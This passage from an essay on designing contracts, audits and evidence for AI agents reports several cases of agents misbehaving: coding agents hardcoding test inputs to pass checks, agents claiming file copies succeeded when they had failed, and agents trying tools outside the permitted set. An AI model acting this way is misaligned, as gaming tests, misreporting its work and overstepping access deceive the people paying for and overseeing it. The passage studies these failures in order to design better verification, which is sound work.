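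A second signal can help the buyer much more. Suppose the buyer plants some records with known errors, and a careful worker catches enough of them 90% of the time and a careless one 30%, independently of the acceptance test. If the buyer pays only when the worker succeeds at both, careful workers collect 85.5% of the time and careless ones 18%. The likelihood ratio rises to 4.75, expected pay falls to 6.33, and the buyer keeps 9.67. Without the planted records, a buyer whose worker has no bond would choose careless work and keep 3, so the records are worth 6.67 per job. If a risk-neutral worker can forfeit 7.57, the records are worth nothing, because the buyer already keeps the whole gain of 10 without them.

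Limited liability also creates an exception to the informativeness principle. Dütting and colleagues explain that with two possible actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the single outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. Suppose a diagnostic tool could sort failed jobs into near misses and gross failures. That would be informative, but if even a near miss is more likely after careless work than after careful work, the contract would still pay only for a pass. The diagnosis would become useful if the worker had a bond and disliked risk, because the contract could then reserve the heaviest penalty for gross failures.

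### When paying for one thing harms another

Care was the only thing that varied in the records job. Most work has several dimensions, and paying for one affects the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if these are missing altogether. The contractor's attention is limited, and any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract here is a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

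This result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, which the paper justifies by supposing that people enjoy work up to a point. The assumption does not hold in the records job, where a fixed fee leads to careless work. With AI agents, it may be more accurate for the model than for the firm that pays for the model's computing time.

The same logic applies when a worker can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Holmström's lecture describes a measure that counts real work and manipulation equally. Suppose each unit of real work is worth 1 to the buyer, and each activity costs the worker half the square of the amount done. If the buyer pays 1 per measured unit, the worker does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the two activities together cost 1, so the joint gain is zero. If the buyer pays 0.5, the worker does half a unit of each, and the joint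 gain is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is half of what the parties could achieve if manipulation were impossible.

A buyer can divide the job instead of weakening the incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This should be easier with software than with staff, since a buyer can hire one agent to fix the format of the records and another to compare them with their sources. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which agents can earn money only from tasks that a machine can verify. This avoids part of the problem by excluding open-ended work such as exploratory research.

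### Software that passed its tests

Software tests are a natural proxy for coding work because they take little effort to run and produce a clear result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading they can be. The researchers gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads structured text to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test asked for both in one query. The written specification required everything in the hidden tests.

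One agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it wrote 2,900 lines that stored the test inputs in a lookup table and were useless for compiling any other program.

That was an extreme case, but the gap was common. Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, while their hidden scores varied widely. A pass on the visible tests therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a contract that paid on it would have given agents hardly any reason to build a working program. The gap also tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it may be ordinary failure, since an agent could honestly try to build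 a database and produce parts that don't fit together, but a buyer who had paid on the visible tests would be just as badly off.

Human review catches more problems than automated tests, but it is noisy too. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers found about half of the changes that passed the automated tests not good enough to accept, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. The agents had only one attempt and dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current agents may do better. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. A contract that paid on a single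 review of this kind could leave about a third of acceptable work unpaid.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well.

### Why a contract may ignore facts it could prove

Under the informativeness principle, a contract would include every useful detail if information were free. Corrao and colleagues explain why sensible parties include far fewer. Front-end costs arise before the work starts, when the parties foresee situations and draft terms to distinguish them. Back-end costs arise afterwards, when someone has to prove what happened. In the paper's model, any front-end cost, however small, makes it best to distinguish only a limited number of performance levels. Back-end costs alone do not have this effect, even when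 they are large.

This is because the benefit of extra precision shrinks faster than its front-end cost. Suppose the parties consider splitting a tier, which covers a range of performance, in two. If that range were half as wide, the drafting cost of the split would fall to about a quarter, but its benefit would fall to about an eighth, so at some point another split isn't worth making. With back-end costs, the buyer pays only for distinctions that bear on what the worker actually did, so costs and benefits stay in proportion.

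Corrao and colleagues work through a procurement example in which contractors differ in a productivity that only they know. The best number of effort tiers is within one of

1 + β² ÷ (12ακ)

Here κ is the front-end cost of telling one effort level from another, α measures how much productivity varies between contractors, and β measures how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive. If α and β are 1 and κ is 1/32, the formula gives about 3.7, and the best contract has four tiers. The formula does not include the value of effort to the buyer, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still use phrases such as "best efforts".

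In the records job, the parties might agree on one price for comparing at least 950 of the 1,000 records with their sources, even if a log could establish the exact number. Holmström's 1979 paper gives some support to such simple terms. Under fairly mild conditions, a contract that ignores a signal can be improved by making pay also depend on whether the signal falls in a certain range.

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents. Language models can draft clauses and generate unusual cases very cheaply, which should lead to more detailed contracts. In the procurement example, cutting the front-end cost by 90% would raise the number of tiers from four to about 28. Rinehart doubts that contracts will become nearly complete, partly because logs and an agent's own explanations may not meet legal standards of proof. The model does not cover this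 problem, since it assumes that evidence can distinguish any two actions at some finite cost. It also allows a fine large enough to deter any provable breach, so it does not show how to handle a worker that has little to lose.

### Paying or stopping partway through

Some jobs reveal useful information before they finish. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies a two-stage job in which the buyer sees the state of the work after the first stage. It compares an ordinary contract, which pays only on the final outcome, with one that also pays after the first stage and one that lets the buyer stop the job at that point.

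In one example of a halfway payment, a student works on a program and gives a presentation midway. The teacher cares only about the finished program, but rewarding a good presentation is a cheaper way to get the student to start early. This reward raises the teacher's expected profit from 2.53 to 2.66.

Their example of stopping a job has a larger effect. A finished task is worth 10 to an employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost always puts the task on course for certain success. If the worker skips this effort, the task reaches a bad state halfway through, but the worker can still spend 4 on a rescue that works 60% of the time. Under an ordinary contract, the chance of a rescue makes skipping so attractive that the employer would have to pay about 10.2 for success to get early effort, more than the task is worth. The employer therefore settles for the rescue and earns 1.2. If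 the contract stops the job in the bad state, a payment of 8.2 is enough to get early effort, and the employer earns about 1.8.

The employer has to be able to commit to stopping the job if it reaches the bad state. At that point, letting the worker attempt a rescue would bring the employer 0.6 × (10 − 8.2) = 1.08 on average, while stopping brings nothing. A worker that expects the employer to let it continue will skip the early effort. A programmatic contract that stops the job automatically would make the threat believable if the program can read the halfway state reliably. Zhang and Fang assume that this state is visible without error.

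Halfway information is not always useful. If each final outcome can follow from only one halfway state, the outcome already reveals that state, and neither new contract does better than the ordinary one. If the worker has no real choice in the first stage, halfway payments add nothing because there is no early behaviour to reward, although the buyer can still avoid unpromising work by stopping. When the halfway state reveals exactly what the worker did in the first stage, either new contract can be far more profitable than the ordinary one. Neither new contract is always better than the other.

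### A procedure for choosing signals

1. Describe the work the buyer wants and the cheapest shortcuts a worker might take, and estimate what each would cost the worker.
2. Estimate how often each possible signal would appear after proper work and after each shortcut. With AI agents, a buyer can run trials in which it instructs some copies to work carefully and others to cut corners.
3. Drop any signal that adds nothing to the ones already chosen, and any that the worker can change without changing the work.
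4. Calculate the smallest difference in pay that makes proper work worthwhile, and add a margin for errors in the estimates. Check that the worker can afford the possible loss and that the buyer still prefers proper work at that price.
5. List what matters to the buyer but has no signal. If the payment would draw effort away from it, find a signal for it, give it to a different agent or weaken the payment.
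6. Add further signals only while they save more than they cost to draft, collect and prove.
7. Keep at least one check that does not affect pay. It should test only what the contract already requires, so that a failure indicates a real defect.

The unpaid check gives the best warning that a proxy is failing. If scores on the paid test rise while scores on the unpaid one stay flat, workers are probably learning to pass the test without getting better at the task. Giving the agent more time may not help, since Zhao and colleagues found that the gap persisted, and sometimes widened, as agents kept revising their code. Other warning signs are that almost everyone passes, that the work contains special handling for the test's examples, or that reviewers often overturn failures.

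A measure that improves without benefiting the buyer is another warning sign. Holmström describes managers at the American bank Wells Fargo who met sales targets by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge, which earned the bank only about $2.6 million. When such signs appear, the buyer should change the measure before raising the bonus, because a larger bonus also increases the reward for gaming the measure.

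## Collecting evidence that an adjudicator can use

A contract can base payment on a signal only if that signal can reach the adjudicator in a reliable form. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer recorded the order, the agent's provider recorded the instruction, and the payment service recorded the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

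A dispute can depend on what the parties agreed, what the agent did, what state resulted, or why it happened. In the records job, the parties agreed that the worker would compare 1,000 records with their sources. The worker's actions are the comparisons it actually made, the resulting state is the corrected database, and the reason for a remaining error might be carelessness or a damaged source file. Evidence that settles one of these questions often doesn't help with the others.

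### Signed records of terms and authority

Two tools from cryptography make it hard to dispute what the parties agreed to. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a document. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses both. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed authorisations called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The merchant first signs the basket and its price. Both mandates contain a hash of that signed basket, so nobody can later attach the user's approval to a different purchase. *AP2 Mandates*, which integrates AP2 into the wider shopping protocol UCP, requires the buyer's platform to sign over the merchant's signature, so neither side can create the full record alone.

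If the user is present, they approve the exact basket. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, the agent signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase falls within the limits. The merchant and the payment processor must return receipts even when they reject a mandate. In a dispute, whoever checks the evidence recalculates the hash of the basket and confirms that the payment and both receipts belong to that basket.

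These records can show what the user and each company saw, which would settle a claim that the user had approved a lower price, but they can't show whether the shirt arrived or matched its description. AP2 also doesn't specify how an agent turns a request into limits. If the agent drafted a mandate that allowed a purchase and the user signed it without reading it, the evidence would favour the merchant. The specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, how long companies keep the records, or how a party to a dispute obtains them.

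The Legal Context Protocol covers the legal terms. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched it with Integra Ledger, a company that makes blockchain tools for the legal industry. According to AAA's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, a company publishes a file at a standard location on its website that identifies the applicable terms, the authority to act and the governing law. The parties can then link a hash of that file to the transaction record. The hash helps if a seller changes its refund policy and later claims that the new version always applied.

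The protocol does not set the terms or require a dispute process, and signed acceptance is optional. AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. A file can state that an agent may sign for a company even if the company never agreed to that. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol also pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, because a $3,000 holiday budget is not consent to every choice within it. If an agent buys a non-refundable fare for $2,900, both protocols could record the deal accurately, and the parties could still dispute whether the user would have accepted it.

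### Action logs and the state behind an action

Neither protocol records how an agent does a job. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems, which would be needed to resolve the shirt dispute.

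An adjudicator who reads a log one entry at a time can reach the wrong conclusion even if the log is complete. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows in which a compliant version and a violating version end with the same action. In one pair, both versions end with the same command to send a customer's order notification, but the earlier steps attach the customer's verified address in the compliant version and somebody else's in the violating one.

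A judging model that saw only the final action flagged 9% of the violations. When it first reconstructed the state of the workflow, such as what a draft contained, who would receive it and whether anyone had approved it, it flagged 96% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 6% of the compliant workflows. Another model caught 97% of the violations but wrongly flagged 18% of the compliant workflows, so it would be a worse basis for a penalty.

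A rule-based checker that could read the earlier steps, but did not work out the resulting state, still left 92% of these violations in place. An evidence clause should therefore cover approvals, recipients and file contents as they stood at the time, as well as the list of commands. The 9% figure is low partly because the researchers chose cases in which the final action looked harmless, and it does not show how common such cases are in ordinary work.

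### Checking the resulting state

An adjudicator that can inspect the result directly may not need to follow every step. In the file-copying contract in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (November 2026), for example, a separate program with read-only access checks the agreed condition every three seconds until the deadline. The agent never sees the results of these checks.

The program returns "fulfilled", "violated" or "not determined". The third verdict matters because a failed check may mean only that the program could not read the service. If the condition becomes true after the deadline, the original verdict stays "violated", even if the system later accepts the work.

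Some agents in the experiment gave a storage site's ordinary name where the service required an internal identifier, so a call could succeed without moving the file. A log of successful calls would have supported an agent's claim that it had finished. The separate program found no file at the destination, so the system gave the agent the correct identifier and made it try again.

The researchers ran seven models on two tasks, copying a file to another site and deleting a file from every site, with 56 runs of each. They used repeated checks up to the deadline as the standard and compared weaker kinds of evidence with it.

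| Evidence used | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Call results and health alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A judging model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One check when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

For copying, the agents' own reports were misleading evidence. Agents claimed success in 21 of the 23 failures (91%) but in only 24 of the 33 successes (73%). A contract that fined agents for not reporting completion would have fined successful agents more often than unsuccessful ones.

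The judging model accepted no failures, but it also rejected 20 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions. On the copying task, it was hardly better than the call results as a basis for penalties. Its catch rate exceeded its false accusation rate by 39 percentage points, compared with 36 for call results and health alarms. A single check of the state worked well for copies but missed more than half of the failed deletions.

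In 20 of the 21 false reports of successful copying, the agent had made at least one relevant check. Some agents found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway, and others took a successfully submitted transfer request as proof that the file had arrived. Likewise, a log showing that a worker opened every source file in the records job would not show that the worker compared anything.

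The researchers then let the separate program decide when a copy was complete. In half of these runs, they delayed transfers so long that no first attempt could meet the deadline. The program accepted 109 of 112 copies, 82 of them after a failed first attempt, and later checks contradicted none of those decisions. For the two models with billing data, this raised the cost of running the model by 5% to 17%.

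These guarantees cover only the stated condition. The copying task compared file sizes, so a file of the right length with the wrong contents would pass. The researchers also excluded agents that deliberately try to evade the check. Telling agents the exact condition and deadline cut failed copies from 23 to 8 out of 56. This is a good reason for a buyer to tell an honest worker how its work will be checked, but a dishonest worker could use the same information to produce a worthless file of the right size.

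### Replaying an action

Checking the final state doesn't explain how the work went wrong. An investigator can sometimes find out by restoring an earlier state in an isolated copy of the system and repeating an action, or by changing one input to see whether the result changes.

Cong and colleagues used replay to audit four weeks of records from an online retailer's marketing agent. They counted a suspicious action only if repeating it from the reconstructed state broke a fixed rule. The agent did well on the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks with only 8% of workflows ending in a violation, but a violation remained unresolved in 61% of risky workflows (the residual risk). For example, a draft could pick up internal pricing information several steps before the agent sent it to an outside marketing platform. The audit cost about $0.0028 per action, cheap enough to use on many small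 contracts.

This kind of replay can show that a particular action would cause a breach from a particular state. It does not show that the agent would choose that action again, since a language model can respond differently each time. To estimate how often the agent would choose it, the investigator would have to repeat the decision many times with the original model version, settings, full instructions and tool responses. That estimate is usually better evidence about the cause than the agent's own explanation.

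### Proof before an action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) describes a system that checks compliance before the agent acts. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. Spending must stay within €2,000, the passport may go only to the consulate, and each hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will not violate any clause. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is valid.

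The main theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests and even if it is malicious. It assumes that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that its own control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it there between the agent's actions. The remaining assumption, called coverage, concerns the formal model of each tool:

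*E*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⟹ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*)

Here *E* covers every state *s′* that a real use of the tool can reach from state *s* with input *i*, and *D* covers every state the model allows for. For any action the model permits, *D* must include every outcome that can really happen, including changes other people make while the tool runs. *D* may also include outcomes that never happen, but the agent may then be unable to prove that some safe actions are safe.

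Suppose the family's agent has already committed €900. If a booking in the model can never cost more than its stated maximum, the agency's agent can prove that a booking of up to €1,100 is within budget, but not one of €1,101. But if the hotel can add a €40 tourist tax that the model leaves out, recorded spending could reach €2,040 even though every proof was valid, because the theorem's coverage assumption would be false.

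The theorem concerns the state that the contract's tools report. To extend it to the real world, the paper also assumes fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the records keep describing the world correctly, which would fail if the hotel charged the tax and the records never showed it. Adequacy means that the clauses express the protection the parties want, which would fail if they allowed a flight and a hotel to be booked for different dates. The agent must also be unable to act outside the Airlock.

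Clauses that call for judgement rely on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt. The proof can show that this expert rated a hotel 8 out of 10, but not that the hotel is pleasant. In the records job, the Airlock could guarantee that the worker opened every source before it submitted its corrections. It could guarantee a careful comparison only if the parties found a way to define one formally.

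The Airlock also keeps a log of its readings and of the accepted requests with their proofs. Both sides can read the log, and entries cannot be changed or removed once added, so either side can take it to an adjudicator. The researchers have checked the mathematics by computer, but have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or what the system would cost to use.

### Contracts on resources and behaviour

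Two frameworks from early 2026 have similar names but depend on different kinds of facts. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) limits what an agent may consume. Each contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and conditions for stopping. If the agent delegates work to other agents, their combined budgets cannot exceed its own. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) covers how an agent behaves, through conditions for starting, conditions that must stay true throughout, rules about actions and steps for recovery.

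Resource limits are easier to verify because the system can count tokens, calls and elapsed time. On 70 coding problems, Ye and Tan found that agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without contracts, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also limited to three attempts instead of six, so the saving does not come from the token budget alone.

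Even a token count is available only after a call ends, so the system can block the next call but not the current one. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. A buyer who cannot spend more than a certain amount should set the contract's limit below that amount.

Behavioural rules need more interpretation. Bhardwaj tested contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models and found about five to seven minor violations per session that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. This shows that having explicit rules helps detect violations, not that it improves behaviour. By default, the software reports these violations but does not correct them.

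A rule might require a tone score of at least 0.7, but the contract software reads that score from another program instead of calculating it. If the score is wrong, the software will correctly apply the rule to a false value. Token counts carry the same risk when only the worker's firm can see its bill from the model provider. In both cases, the contract should specify who produces the number and how the other side can check it.

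### Missing and selective evidence

It is hard to prove that an agent did not do something. If a log has no entry for a comparison, the agent may have skipped it or may have used a tool that nobody was logging. In a follow-up to the file-copying experiment, agents attempted 117 calls to tools outside the permitted set, including 64 to an operation that offered another way to place the file. The system blocked all of them, but if it had allowed them, a log of only the permitted tools would have made some completed work look like an omission. A missing entry is good evidence of missing work only if the agent had no unlogged way to do that work. An omission can also hide someone else's fault, which makes it harder to assign blame.

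A worker may also log selectively on purpose. It could run the records job five times and submit only the cleanest log, or record its comparisons only for the records it expects the buyer to sample. Hashing a finished log does not prevent this, because the hash protects only what the worker chose to include. It is better for the worker to number the entries, include in each one a hash of the previous entry, and send the latest hash to the buyer at regular intervals during the job. The worker then cannot remove or rewrite an earlier entry without leaving a mismatch. It can still write an entry that is false from the start, so the most important entries should come from a system it does not control, such as the server that holds the source files.

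The accused party often holds the best evidence. Bull and Watson's remedy is to fine the worker unless it produces a record that only careful work would leave. This makes careful workers bear the risk of losing their records. If 2% of them lose their logs by accident and each then forfeits a bond of 20, the average careful worker loses 0.40 per job, which is a tenth of its profit of 4 at the original price of 10.

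Keeping a second copy elsewhere reduces that risk. Under AP2, both the shopping agent and the merchant may be able to supply the purchase records, so neither can hide the evidence by deleting its own copy. A buyer can also hide evidence. If the worker delivers its corrections to the buyer's database and the buyer alone controls the access log, the worker may be unable to prove that it delivered on time.

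### A checklist for evidence clauses

1. For each promise, decide whether a dispute would concern the terms, the actions, the resulting state or the cause, and name the record that would settle it.
2. Before work starts, have both sides sign the terms and store a hash of them. Record which person or firm each agent represents and who gave it authority.
3. Write down the exact condition to check, the identifiers it uses, the deadline and how often someone will check. If the contents matter, don't check only the size or the number of records.
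4. Have someone other than the party under obligation run the check, and let both sides read the results.
5. Log every route by which the agent can act. Include the approvals, recipients and file versions that give each action its meaning.
6. Number the log entries, link them with hashes, and exchange the latest hash during the job.
7. Save the starting state, model version, settings, instructions and tool responses if either side may want a replay.
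8. List the assumptions behind every score or formal proof, and name who pays if one of them turns out to be false.
9. Keep copies with at least two parties for longer than the period in which either side can make a claim, and give the adjudicator a way to obtain them.
10. Decide in advance what happens if a record is missing. Allow a verdict of "not determined", and let a party show that it lost the record through an outage it did not cause.

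## Deciding how often to audit and how much to penalise

An audit of the records job costs 4, but the buyer does not need to audit every job. If the worker has a bond at stake and cannot predict which jobs the buyer will audit, a few audits can make careful work the better choice on every job. The designer has to choose the audit rate and the penalty together, because a larger penalty lets the buyer audit less often.

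### Audits for hidden carelessness

Suppose the buyer pays 10 whether or not the records pass the acceptance test, and audits some jobs at random. The audit always reveals whether the worker was careful. A careless worker that it catches keeps the fee but loses its bond of 20. Carelessness saves the worker 5, so if *p* is the audit probability, care is worthwhile when

20*p* ≥ 5, which means *p* ≥ 0.25

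The buyer then spends 0.25 × 4 = 1 per job on audits. The joint gain is 9, compared with 6 if the buyer audited every job.

The buyer can reduce the cost further by auditing only jobs that fail the acceptance test. A failed test is weak grounds for taking a worker's bond, but careless jobs fail far more often than careful ones, about 40% of the time compared with 5%. If the buyer audits each failed job with probability *r*, a careless worker expects to lose 0.40 × *r* × 20 = 8*r*, so *r* must be at least 0.625 to deter carelessness. Because careful workers seldom fail, the buyer then audits only about 3% of jobs, at an average cost of 0.125 per job.

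Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches 80% of careless workers and wrongly fails 5% of careful ones. Carelessness then raises an audited worker's chance of losing the bond by only 75 percentage points, so random audits must cover 5 ÷ (0.75 × 20), or one third, of all jobs.

| Audit rule | Audits that never err: probability | Cost per job | Audits that catch 80% and condemn 5%: probability | Cost per job | Careful worker's average loss |
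|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any job, at random | 25% | 1.00 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Failed jobs only | 62.5% | 0.125 | 79% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Auditing only failed jobs also protects careful workers from false findings, since few of them ever face an audit.

This saving lasts only as long as careless work keeps failing the test. Suppose a worker finds a shortcut that passes 95% of the time, as often as careful work. Even if the buyer audits every failure, the worker expects to lose only 1 and still saves 5. To deter the shortcut, the buyer would also have to audit about 21% of the jobs that pass, which brings the audit cost back to 1 per job. A buyer should therefore audit a few passing jobs at random to check whether the test still detects careless work. The US tax authority, the IRS, did something similar in the 1980s. Every two or three years it audited 50,000 random tax returns line by line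 and used the results to build the secret formula that selected returns for ordinary audits, according to *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article.

### Reports that the other side can pay to check

Sometimes the buyer needs to learn what circumstances the worker faced rather than what it did. Costly state verification is the theory of contracts in which one party reports a private fact and the other can pay to check it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties, one of which receives a random income that the other can see only through a costly audit.

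Among reports that don't trigger an audit, the informed party will choose the one with the smallest payment, so all such reports must lead to the same payment. A report that triggers an audit must cost the informed party less than that payment, even counting the cost of the audit, or the party would never make that report. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract of this kind sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when income falls below some level.

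Ordinary debt works this way. A firm pays its lender a fixed sum and keeps its accounts private unless it declares bankruptcy, when outsiders examine what is left. Gale and Hellwig (1985) analysed this case and found that the best loan contract has a fixed repayment and gives the lender whatever the firm owns if it fails to pay. An insurance policy with a deductible is similar, because the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

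Suppose an agent sells data for a client and promises to pay the client 50 from the proceeds. Sales are either 100 or 20, and only the agent knows which. If they are 20, it reports a shortfall and hands over all 20. The client could audit every reported shortfall, but Townsend showed that this is wasteful. An agent that sold 100 and lied would be certain to lose everything, so it prefers honesty by a wide margin, and the client can audit less often until that margin disappears. An honest agent with sales of 100 keeps 50. A dishonest one hands over 20 and keeps 80, unless an audit takes it all. If π is the audit probability, honesty is at least as good when

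50 ≥ (1 − π) × 80 + π × 0, which means π ≥ 0.375

The client avoids more than 60% of the audits and still gets a truthful report.

Townsend's general truth-telling constraint has the same form. When the true state is *w*, the agent must do at least as well by reporting *w* as by reporting any other state *w′*:

[1 − π(*w*)] *U*[*y*(*w*) − *h*(*w*)] + π(*w*) *U*[*y*(*w*) − *d*(*w*, *w*) − μ] ≥ [1 − π(*w′*)] *U*[*y*(*w*) − *h*(*w′*)] + π(*w′*) *U*[*y*(*w*) − *d*(*w*, *w′*) − μ]

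Here *y* is the agent's income, *h* is its payment if there is no audit, *d* is its payment if an audit finds state *w* after a given report, μ is the cost of the audit (which the agent bears in this model), and *U* converts money into the agent's satisfaction. The left side is the value to the agent of telling the truth, and the right side is the value of lying. Random auditing helps because the client needs to audit only often enough to make the left side as large as the right.

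### Claims of damaged records

The records job can include a report too. Suppose the source records arrive damaged in 20% of jobs, only the worker can tell when this has happened, and the contract pays 5 extra for the repairs. A false claim gains 5 if nobody checks it. If an audit exposes it, the worker gets no extra payment and loses its bond of 20. With a probability *q* of auditing each claim, lying does not pay when

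5(1 − *q*) ≤ 20*q*, which means *q* ≥ 0.20

The buyer can therefore audit one claim in five. Since honest workers claim on 20% of jobs, this costs 0.20 × 0.20 × 4 = 0.16 per job, compared with 0.80 for auditing every claim.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, write this condition more generally for agents built on language models. A false report doesn't pay if

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*(false) − *C*(true)

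where *p* is the chance of detection, *V* the gain from an undetected lie, *L* the penalty, and each *C* the cost of writing that report. They tested the idea with a trading agent that sought approval from a risk-managing agent, which audited some of its claims at random. Checking a few randomly chosen claims kept bad approvals about as rare as checking all of them. But bad approvals stayed rare across all the audit rates they tried, so this is only weak evidence that the threat of audits kept the trader honest. The requirement to state its position in a form that a program could check may have done much of the work.

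Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, extended the theory to a principal that collects money from agents whose wealth it does not know. In the most efficient schemes, wealthier agents pay more, and the principal is more likely to audit agents who report less wealth, which makes it risky for a rich agent to pretend to be poor. The principal also generally pays agents a rebate after an audit. Mookherjee and Png (1989) likewise found that, across a wide range of tax and insurance problems, it is best to audit at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

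The rebate works because an agent that makes a false claim cannot collect it. In the records job, the buyer could pay 4 extra for an unaudited claim and 10 extra for one that an audit confirms. If the buyer audits one claim in six, an honest claimant still receives 4 + (6 ÷ 6) = 5 extra on average, and a false claim is still unprofitable. The cost of audits falls from 0.16 to 0.13 per job.

In exchange, an honest worker's pay depends on luck. Border told Caltech that it might be unfair for a government to "throw the dice" and pay rebates to only some honest taxpayers. This matters less for a firm whose agents make thousands of claims a year, because the luck evens out. A more practical problem is that each audit of an honest claim now costs the buyer 10 (4 for the audit and 6 for the rebate), so the buyer has more reason to skip the audit.

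### When the buyer decides after delivery

All these calculations assume that the buyer carries out the audits it promised. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains why it may not. Once the threat of an audit has led the agent to report truthfully, the principal gains nothing by paying for one. It is also very hard for anyone else to tell whether the principal is following a random audit policy. If every worker in the records job is careful, each audit costs 4 and finds nothing. A buyer that could decide after delivery whether to audit would stop auditing, and a worker that foresaw this would be careless.

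Economists model this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose the buyer keeps the forfeited bonds. An audit costs 4 and brings in 20 if the work was careless, so the buyer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing only when 20% of work is careless. The worker is indifferent between careful and careless work only when the buyer audits 25% of jobs. The equilibrium is at those two rates, because at any others at least one side would want to change its behaviour.

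The average job is then worth 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 to the buyer. Forfeited bonds just cover the cost of the audits, so the buyer keeps 3.6 after paying the fee. If it could commit to auditing 25% of jobs, it would keep 5. The worker keeps 4 in both cases, so the buyer bears the whole loss from being unable to commit.

Changing the game's numbers can also have unexpected effects. If an audit costs 2 instead of 4, the share of careless work falls to 10%, but the buyer still audits 25% of jobs. If carelessness saves the worker more, the buyer audits more often and the share of careless work stays the same. Having more honest workers may not reduce careless work either. *The Tax Compliance Game*, by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, models a tax authority that cannot commit, facing some taxpayers who always comply and others who cheat when it pays. As Caltech explains, changing the proportion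 of potential cheats affects neither the number of audits nor the number of people who lie. If half the workers in the records job were always careful, the other half would be careless 40% of the time, and the overall share of careless work would still be 20%. That share falls only if fewer than 20% of workers are willing to cut corners.

An acceptance test makes the threat of an audit more believable. If the buyer audits only the jobs that fail the test, careless work is much easier to find, and an audit pays for itself once 3% of all work is careless. The buyer then keeps about 5.6 per job without having committed to anything.

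The buyer has a reason to audit if it receives the forfeited bonds. If the contract sent them to a charity instead, the buyer would gain nothing by catching anyone and would never audit. When the buyer does receive the bonds, someone independent should carry out the audit, as with the acceptance test.

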